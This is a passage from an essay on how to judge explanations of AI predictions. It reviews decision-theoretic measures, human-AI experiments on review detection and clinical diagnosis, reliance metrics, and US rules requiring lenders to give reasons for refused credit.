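Harding and colleagues use the same condition to answer Kitcher and Salmon's complaint that van Fraassen's theory lets anything explain anything. In an example van Fraassen cited, a doctor attributes a death on the road to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that the kind of connection an explanation reports varies with the context. Harding and colleagues think the connection is causal every time, and that each speaker picks the part of the causal story that the audience needs. The barrister, for instance, is addressing a jury, and the carriage-builder is talking to engineers who will design the next carriage.

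Nyrup and Robinson have no such condition, which matters for AI systems. The patient's daughter needs to know how often the coma model is wrong when it predicts no recovery, but that error rate did not cause the prediction about her parent. Under Harding and colleagues' theory, the rate would therefore not be an explanation of the prediction, however much it helped her. Their formula can still measure how much it helped, because the formula applies to any message that changes what people do.

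*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to directions, which explain how to do something rather than why it happened. Fifty people wrote 1,200 messages to guide a partner to hidden treasure on 24 maze-like maps, which the writers could see in full. A language model turned each message into a plan for a simulated player, which could see only its immediate surroundings. The researchers scored each message by whether the player found the treasure, how far it travelled and how often it had to ask for a new plan.

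They then gave messages with low, medium and high scores to 150 new participants. People who received any message took routes about eight steps shorter on average than people who received none, and each higher level of quality shortened routes by about four more steps. A separate group rated the high-scoring messages as more helpful. A simulated listener can therefore predict which explanations will help real people, at least when everyone agrees that the goal is to find the treasure quickly.

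### From one answer to many patients

A hospital needs to know whether a kind of explanation improves thousands of decisions, not just one like Bob's. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) provide a framework for this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They describe a decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, a utility for each combination of action and state, and the signals the person receives before choosing. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease, and the signals are the patient's data, a model's prediction and perhaps an explanation of the prediction.

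Suppose a biopsy has a utility of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and doing no biopsy has a utility of 0.5 either way. Using invented figures, suppose 30% of patients have the disease. Without any information about individual patients, the doctor can biopsy everyone, for an average utility of 0.30, or nobody, for an average of 0.50. The baseline is the higher of these averages, 0.50.

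Now suppose the data mark 30% of patients as high risk, and 80% of these have the disease. An ideal reasoner does a biopsy on every high-risk patient and on nobody else, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. In general, the best average that anyone can achieve with a signal $V$ is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid V = v\right]\right]$$

For each value $v$ of the signal, the ideal reasoner works out the chance of each state $s$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages that expected utility over all values of the signal.

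A real doctor will do less well. Suppose she never does a biopsy without the explanation. With it, she does one on two thirds of the high-risk patients, chosen without regard to who is really ill. That is 20% of all patients, so her average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. Guo and colleagues define three values, which in this example are:

| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Ideal use of the data, minus the baseline | 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09 |
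| Human-complementary | Ideal use of the data, minus ideal use of the doctor's decisions without the explanation | 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09 |
| Behavioural | The doctor with the explanation, minus the doctor without it | 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06 |

The theoretic value is the most anyone can improve on the baseline by using the data. If it is close to zero, a hospital could do almost as well by recommending the same action for every patient. A doctor who starts below the baseline can gain more than the theoretic value, but she could get part of that gain by following that simple policy. The behavioural value is the effect of showing the explanation, which researchers can measure by giving it to some doctors at random. The doctor in the example starts at the baseline, so she gains two thirds of what was possible for her.

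The human-complementary value accounts for what the doctor already notices. Because she makes the same decision for everyone, her decisions contain no information about who is ill. Suppose a colleague biopsies half of the high-risk patients. An ideal reasoner who saw only the colleague's decisions could reach 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.545, so the data can add only 0.045. Guo and colleagues suggest measuring this before designing an explanation, by asking people to make decisions without one.

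However, this value measures the information in someone's decisions, not how good the decisions are. Suppose a doctor does biopsies on all the low-risk patients and none of the others. Her average is only 0.21, but an ideal reasoner could reach 0.59 by doing the opposite of what she does. The human-complementary value is therefore zero, although she has more to gain than anyone. The same problem can arise with a doctor who notices the right things but weighs them badly.

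Guo and colleagues also calculated these values for diagnosing heart trouble, using real hospital records that included chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They then asked how well an ideal reasoner could do from the explanation alone. Examples of similar patients contained more information about the disease than SHAP or LIME scores, but all three contained far less than the full data. No doctors took part, and the researchers produced the "human" decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports.

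### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the patient's data and the model's prediction. A method such as SHAP computes its scores from these two things:

$$Z = \mathcal{E}(X, \hat{Y}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

Here $X$ is the data, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $Z$ is the explanation. The equation holds because patients with the same data and prediction all get the same explanation, so it can't help anyone tell which of them are ill. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the data that went into it.

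Guo and colleagues go too far in concluding that anyone who offers people explanations is assuming that those people are not perfectly rational. Their ideal reasoner not only reasons well but also knows how likely the disease is for every possible combination of data. A doctor who reasons flawlessly may not know this, because she has never seen enough patients. A model trained on thousands of patients can give her some of that knowledge through its predictions and explanations. Similarly, Bob can gain from Alice's answer because she knows how fires start and he does not, whereas the ideal reasoner would already know.

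The proof is still useful because it directs attention to what a particular person lacks. Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of people:

- **Someone who sees the data unclearly** may benefit from a highlighted region or word that she would have missed or taken a long time to find.
- **Someone who knows the facts but chooses badly** may use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is right, for example by checking whether the model relied on things that she also considers important.
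- **Someone who knows nothing about how the data or the predictions relate to the disease** has no basis for judging an explanation. She needs direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

On this account, feature attributions should be most useful to people with partial knowledge. A doctor who sees that a model gave great weight to an enlarged heart can compare this with what she knows about the disease. The same score would mean very little to the patient's daughter.

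An explanation can also be valuable without containing any information about the individual patient. For instance, a doctor might be told that a model is often wrong about patients with kidney disease. This statement is the same for every patient, so it doesn't show which ones are ill, but it may prompt her to rely more on what she has observed herself. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation can help even if people can't use it to verify the recommendation.

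### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from a travel website, and paid online workers wrote the fakes. Each group had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while a simple model was right about 87% of the time.

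Some groups saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw the two most similar reviews from its training data (one genuine and one fake), or a heatmap that highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the model. For one group, Lai and Tan highlighted ten words at random. Participants who saw only the verdict were right 61.9% of the time. Guo and colleagues calculated how much each explanation added:

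| Explanation shown with the verdict | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

They link these gains to how much room for improvement people had without explanations, when their own decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. But this can't explain why random highlighting worked almost as well as real highlighting.

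The likely reason is that highlighting of any kind made people follow the model more. Participants agreed with its verdict 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. If people agree with the model on a share $t$ of the reviews, and do so equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy is

$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1 - t)$$

This gives 71% for the real heatmap and 67% for the random one. The actual figures were 72.5% and about 69%, so greater agreement accounts for nearly all of the improvement. There is also no sign that the real highlights helped people catch the model's mistakes. Participants in every group followed correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was statistically significant with the random heatmap and not with the real one.

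Lai and Tan told some participants that the model was only 50% accurate, which should have made its verdict worthless. These participants still followed the model more, and were right more often, than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

### Can a useless explanation be a good one?

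If an explanation is as good as the decisions that follow from it, the random heatmap was a fairly good explanation, because participants made better decisions with it. But the model was so much more accurate than the participants that anything that made them defer to it would have helped. Telling them truthfully that the model was about 87% accurate, with no explanation, raised their accuracy to 74.6%, more than either heatmap did, and letting the model decide would have raised accuracy further.

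The random heatmap need not count as a good explanation under the pragmatic criterion, because nobody can infer from random highlighting why the model reached its verdict, and participants must have succeeded without that inference. But the result shows that researchers can't test the criterion by measuring success alone, because they can't tell from success whether people used the content of an explanation or were merely impressed that there was one.

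A random heatmap can serve as a control for a real one, as a placebo does in a drug trial. The real heatmap improved accuracy by only about 0.03 over the random one, and their confidence intervals overlap. The content did have some effect, because participants agreed with the model significantly more often when they saw the real highlights. But most of the explanation's apparent value came from showing any heatmap at all.

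Researchers should also report results separately for cases where the model is wrong. When a model is right 87% of the time, agreeing with it more often raises people's average accuracy, which hides the extra mistakes they copy. If the model were right only half the time in a new setting, agreeing with it more often would not help these participants, and if it were right less often than that, the heatmap would make them less accurate. An explanation that helps people recognise errors should remain useful when the model's accuracy falls.

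### When people and the model are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated earlier studies in which explanations had helped people with tasks such as predicting loan defaults and estimating house prices. In all of these studies, the AI system working alone did better than people who had its help. They therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. When accuracy is similar, people gain little by following the AI blindly, and people and the AI can correct each other's mistakes.

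Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. Everyone in the comparison saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted words that supported the answer, highlighted words for both possible answers, or explanations by human experts. An "adaptive" version highlighted words for the alternative answer only when the AI was unsure, in the hope of making people more careful.

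People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but showing them explanations did not help significantly more than showing them the AI's confidence. According to Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, with little change overall. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the effects on accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01.

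Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of these explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained. They argue that their framework would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the result was known. Predicting behaviour from information alone also looks unreliable, because the random heatmap raised accuracy by 0.07 even though its ten random words can hardly contain much useful information.

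### Evidence from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effects the experiments measured. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to this second comparison.

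This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI quality. They also grouped all kinds of explanation together. If explanations help only when they suit the audience and the purpose, as the pragmatic criterion implies, an average effect near zero could include some explanations that helped and others that did harm. The results varied enormously between experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined account for only part of the variation.

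They did not examine whether results differed when participants found out if their decisions had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers and found that only ten included groups who received such feedback. They compared people using AI help with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. Without explanations, they found no good evidence that feedback mattered.

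This fits Guo and colleagues' account of whom explanations help. People can't tell what a highlighted word is worth until they know how often such words go with correct answers, and feedback teaches them this. But only 24 of the 370 effects came from groups with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment randomly assigned feedback to test its effect, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Feedback is also hard to provide in some settings where people most want explanations. A participant can learn at once whether a hotel review was fake, while a doctor who relies on the coma model may have to wait a year.

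### A known truth and an agreed utility

To calculate any of Guo and colleagues' values, researchers must know which decisions were right in a large enough set of cases. This was easy for the hotel reviews, because the researchers who collected them had paid for the fakes. It is harder for biopsies, since a doctor who decides against one may never find out whether the patient was ill. In the hospital records example, Guo and colleagues used blood tests to determine who had heart trouble. With the coma model, if a family ends life support because of a prediction, nobody will ever know whether the patient would have woken up.

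The calculation also needs a lot of data. No two X-rays are identical, so a calculation based directly on the records would give the ideal reasoner a perfect score just for remembering how each case turned out. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the ideal reasoner does about as well on cases it has not seen. The upper limit on what people can achieve is therefore an estimate that depends partly on how the researchers group the cases.

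People must also agree on the utilities. Giving "no biopsy" a utility of 0.5 implies that a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 50%. Suppose frail patients would accept one only if the chance were above 85%. Their utility for no biopsy is then 0.85, and since even high-risk patients have only an 80% chance of disease, the best policy is to do no biopsies. The doctor's average without the explanation is 0.85. If the explanation again leads her to do biopsies on two thirds of the high-risk patients, her average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.84. The explanation is now worth −0.01 instead of 0.06.

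Guo and colleagues recognise that utilities may be uncertain, and note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. They propose repeating the calculation for every possible threshold between acting and not acting, and reporting the worst result. If one explanation contains more useful information than another at every threshold, it is more informative for any decision about the disease, whatever the utilities are.

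This helps less when the ranking changes with the threshold, because one explanation may be better for cautious patients and another for bold ones. The worst case can also be uninformative. In the biopsy example, the data are no use to anyone with a threshold above 80%, so the worst-case theoretic value is zero, even though many patients would benefit. The calculation also covers only what an ideal reasoner could learn from an explanation. The frail patient is worse off because of what the doctor does with the explanation, so someone still has to decide whether a biopsy is worth the risk to her.

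## Trials of explanations with clinicians

An explanation's value to a patient depends on what her doctor does with it, and several research teams have tested how clinicians use explanations. These trials mostly examine whether explanations help doctors know when to follow an AI system's advice and when to overrule it, which is the benefit people most often claim for them in medicine.

### Three kinds of advice from a language model

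Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. Each case consisted of a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis instead of picking one from a menu.

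The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without help, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, a language model that accepts images as well as text. The first of these three got a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second got five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third got a step-by-step explanation that ended in one diagnosis. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the advice.

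| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

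The last two columns give ranges because the figures depend on whether GPT-4's reasoning was correct. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases, and radiologists who saw its step-by-step explanation followed it in at least 91% of those, so they must have been right in at least 73% of all cases. Their accuracy was below 80%, because GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists. These figures imply that the unaided group was right in 60% to 68% of cases.

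Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. It did compared with the list, but not compared with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists accepted wrong advice about equally often with and without the reasoning. They also accepted 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning. Such a high rate would be unexpected if they were checking each step, although some may have recognised the right diagnosis from the image and ignored the reasoning.

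Some of the gain probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 16 cases instead of 15. The step-by-step group stayed ahead when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. They also repeated the comparison using only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without help, and the step-by-step format had no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could make the most difference. It is still unclear how much of the 12 points is due to the explanation.

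The researchers suggest that the list did badly because naming five diagnoses made the radiologists less likely to think of a sixth. This is surprising, because doctors consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. However, GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 13 cases and second in another three, so a radiologist who chose the first entry in those three cases was wrong even though the correct diagnosis was on the list. GPT-4 never put the correct diagnosis in the last three places.

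The evidence about wrong advice comes from very few cases. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in four cases with the step-by-step explanation and in five with the bare diagnosis, and everyone in a group saw the same cases. The radiologists also worked online with no patient waiting. The study used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which newer models outperform. A more accurate model would leave fewer mistakes to catch, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list could work better with such a model.

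They also acknowledge that a language model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. This lack of faithfulness matters little to a radiologist who reads that a lesion has a bright rim, because she can check the scan herself.

### Saliency maps for brain tumours

A saliency map contains no statement that a doctor could check in this way. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested such maps with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them trainees. The neurosurgeons judged whether each of 25 brain scans showed a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a tumour called glioma, or a lower grade. They judged each scan first alone, then after seeing a model's prediction, and then after also seeing a saliency map for that prediction. The researchers had compared 16 methods for making these maps and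 chosen the most faithful.

The model was right about 88% of the time. Since it was wrong on a known set of scans, the published counts also show how often the neurosurgeons shared its mistakes:

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 576 of 670 (86%) | 612 of 670 (91%) | 616 of 670 (92%) |
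| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 39 of 89 (44%) | 47 of 89 (53%) | 46 of 89 (52%) |

The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but the map produced no significant further improvement (p = 0.35). After seeing the map, the neurosurgeons changed 13 answers, nine correctly and four incorrectly.

When there are only two possible answers, a doctor's accuracy depends on three quantities:

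$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

Here $q$ is the model's accuracy, $a_R$ is how often the doctor agrees with it when it is right, and $a_W$ is how often she agrees when it is wrong. Seeing the prediction raised $a_R$ by about 5 percentage points and $a_W$ by about 9. This made the neurosurgeons more accurate overall because the model was right so often. If they had reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 63% of the time, they would have done better without it. To help them overrule the model, the map needed to lower $a_W$ without lowering $a_R$ much, but it left both almost unchanged.

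Jin and colleagues attribute this to the maps' lack of reasons or descriptions of clinical features. Without these, a neurosurgeon could see that the model had responded to the tumour but not how it had interpreted it. A sensible-looking map could also mislead her. The neurosurgeons rated each map from 0 to 10 for how well it matched their own judgement. One map for a wrong prediction averaged 6.65, while one for a correct prediction averaged 3.13.

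The design may have put the maps at a slight disadvantage. The neurosurgeons had already answered twice before they saw one, and some may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

### Advice from a biased model

An earlier American trial tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. Between April 2022 and January 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. For each patient, they estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

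They first judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations. Accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
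|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The images should have revealed the bias. According to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan account of the trial, the images clearly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

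Any of these clinicians could have said that weak bones are no sign of pneumonia. But to use the explanation, they had to recognise the highlighted patch as bone, consider what a model could learn from it, conclude that the model was probably responding to the patient's age, and decide how much to discount the prediction. Telling them "This model relies on the patient's age" would have saved most of that work, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a sentence.

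### Correct and faulty reasons for an insulin dose

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested explanations in words and numbers instead of images. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a feature attribution method lists the ten most important influences on each dose. This method scores combinations of inputs as well as single ones.

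Eight clinicians in China chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the model's dose, and then with both the dose and the explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| | Alone | With the model's dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

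The dose and explanation together reduced errors significantly compared with working alone, but the explanation's own contribution was not significant. The improvement came mainly from the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience. The senior clinicians' doses hardly changed.

In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that the scores no longer matched the right influences, and did not tell the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for the juniors. In the experiment with hotel reviews, by contrast, randomly highlighted words helped almost as much as real ones. The content of the insulin explanations must therefore have affected the clinicians. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it does not show how much worse the doses became.

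The way He and colleagues produced the correct explanations is also a problem. After doctors reviewed early versions, the team forced the method to agree with medical knowledge, which made the explanations more plausible but possibly less faithful to the model. In one case, a patient's blood glucose had risen after a smaller dose of insulin. The original explanation listed this rise as a reason to give less insulin, and the revised one listed it as a reason to give more. If the rise had in fact lowered the model's recommended dose, the revision hid a mistake that the clinician needed to see.

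### Information, checking and persuasion

The insulin study suggests why the same explanation can help one doctor and not another. A senior clinician probably already knows which glucose readings matter for the dose before lunch, but a junior may not, so a list of influences can teach her something about the case. This fits Guo, Ustun and Hullman's argument that an explanation has value only if it supplies something its reader lacks. But someone who needs to be told what matters will also find it hard to notice when the list is wrong, and faulty explanations did harm the juniors most.

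To overrule bad advice, a doctor needs an explanation that she can compare with something other than the model, and that looks noticeably different when the model is wrong. The radiologists could compare a sentence with a scan. The neurosurgeons could confirm that the map covered the tumour, but it would probably have done so whether or not the model had graded the tumour correctly.

The remaining effect of explanations is persuasion, which improves decisions only if the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes a small experiment in which explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. In another study in the review, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations and were less accurate than with the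 simplest AI advice.

Doctors may not look at the explanation when they most need it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, with a researcher playing the nurse, and prescribed treatment for six simulated patients with sepsis. Ud Din and colleagues found that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

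Some researchers have therefore designed explanations that make doctors compare alternatives. One team gave 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. Another showed 16 clinicians similar earlier cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues consider these approaches more promising than saliency maps, which makes sense because evidence against a diagnosis gives a doctor something specific to look for. But both studies were small, and the gain of about two percentage points is no larger than effects that other trials could not distinguish from chance.

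### What clinicians like and what helps them

Researchers often ask clinicians whether an explanation is clear or useful instead of measuring what they do with it. The answers are usually favourable. Ud Din and colleagues counted how many studies reported a positive effect on each outcome, among those that measured it directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
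| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations. The review cites the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, but nearly all of it came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, which is the main reason for wanting explanations. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians.

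*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) shows that rating explanations can be far from a test of judgement. Ten Italian clinicians saw predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital, with three kinds of explanation. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how "actionable", meaning here whether they felt it helped them make a proper decision. The two ratings tended to rise together, and the clinicians liked SHAP best because it was simple.

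The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although half were wrong and they knew that some were. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. However, "wrong" meant that the prediction differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, which may not always have been right. The clinicians also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have made them trust the later ones. Still, an explanation is hardly actionable in any useful sense if people who read it accept most of the mistakes.

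Other results support this. The radiologists found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, though only one clearly improved their diagnoses. The senior clinicians in the insulin study became more confident without becoming more accurate. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often understood explanations less well than they thought.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports an exception. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, which were parts of earlier images that the model had rated as similar. The last improvement was not significant. But clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve,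 while those who found them unhelpful tended to get worse (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error).

This gives ratings some value, but only after clinicians have seen the explanations. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only ten people.

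### Measuring whether reliance was justified

Nicolson and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether clinicians followed the model at the right times. Let $R = 1$ if a clinician moved closer to the model's estimate after seeing it, and $E = 1$ if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than her first one. Otherwise each is 0. Her reliance is then

- **appropriate** if $R = E$
- **too little** if $R = 0$ and $E = 1$
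- **too much** if $R = 1$ and $E = 0$.

Clinicians' reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images when they saw only the model's estimate and 69.2% when they also saw an explanation, which was not a significant change. Appropriate reliance is a better measure than agreement with the model because it does not reward a clinician for following bad advice. But it can count a good revision as excessive reliance when the truth lies between the two estimates. Suppose a fetus is 214 days old, the clinician estimates 200 and the model estimates 230. The model is further off, so if the clinician changes her estimate to 214, her reliance counts as excessive even though her answer is now exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not show whether an estimate improved, so researchers should report accuracy alongside it.

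### What a null result shows

An explanation may have helped even when a trial finds no significant benefit. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased model caused an 11-point loss. The confidence interval for how much explanations reduced that loss ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they could have made it slightly worse or undone more than half of it.

An average can also hide opposite effects. Of the ten clinicians who estimated fetal age, six did better with explanations and four did worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One of the four who did worse said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Some of this variation must be chance, but a hospital would want to know whether an explanation reliably makes certain doctors perform worse, and that could not be determined from the meta-analysis of 106 experiments.

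A null result also applies only to the purpose the researchers tested. An X-ray with the bones highlighted was little help to a clinician diagnosing a breathless patient, but it could be very useful to a developer who had days to look through hundreds of images to find out whether the model was biased.

These trials do not refute the pragmatic criterion, because it does not imply that explanations will work. They are evidence against the belief that showing doctors almost any explanation makes AI safer. The criterion's main rival is faithfulness, and someone who judged explanations only by faithfulness would have to call the brain tumour maps good, since the researchers had picked the most faithful of 16 methods. The pragmatic criterion implies that the maps were poor explanations for deciding when to overrule the model, a more useful conclusion for a hospital choosing what to put on its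 screens.

However, a vendor could defend any explanation against such a verdict by changing its stated purpose after the trial. If doctors made no better decisions, the vendor could say the aim was to make them more comfortable with the system. The vendor could also blame the conditions of the trial. That objection has some force against an online experiment, but less against a study, reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, in which 45 emergency doctors saw heatmaps of chest X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

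Nicolson and colleagues argue that researchers must define the use and purpose of an explanation before they can test whether it is beneficial. If the stated purpose is to help doctors overrule wrong advice, it is concerning when senior clinicians grow more confident but their insulin doses get no better. A vendor who had never stated a purpose could present the same result as evidence of customer satisfaction.

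## Reasons given for a refused loan

When lenders in the United States refuse someone credit, they must explain why. Lawmakers stated the purposes of these explanations at the outset, so nobody can defend a useless explanation by inventing a new purpose for it afterwards. A reason that serves one of these purposes well may do little for another.

### What lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and, since a 1976 amendment, has required lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision in an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying only that she did not reach the qualifying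 score is not specific enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on these rules. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see its relevance, as with the age of her car. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

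*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces two purposes in the history of this law. One is to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they must explain their decisions. The other is to educate applicants about where they fell short, so that they can improve their position or correct errors in their records. Someone who has borrowed too much on her credit card needs to pay some of it back, while someone whose card balance is wrong in the lender's file needs to have it corrected.

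As of 2026, lenders must still give reasons for refusing a loan, but related protections have become weaker. In 2022 the CFPB confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must give accurate reasons too. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the underlying requirements did not change. On 22 April 2026 it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects, even if nobody intended them. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary of the regulation, now states that ECOA does not recognise this "disparate-impact liability". Deliberately treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains illegal.

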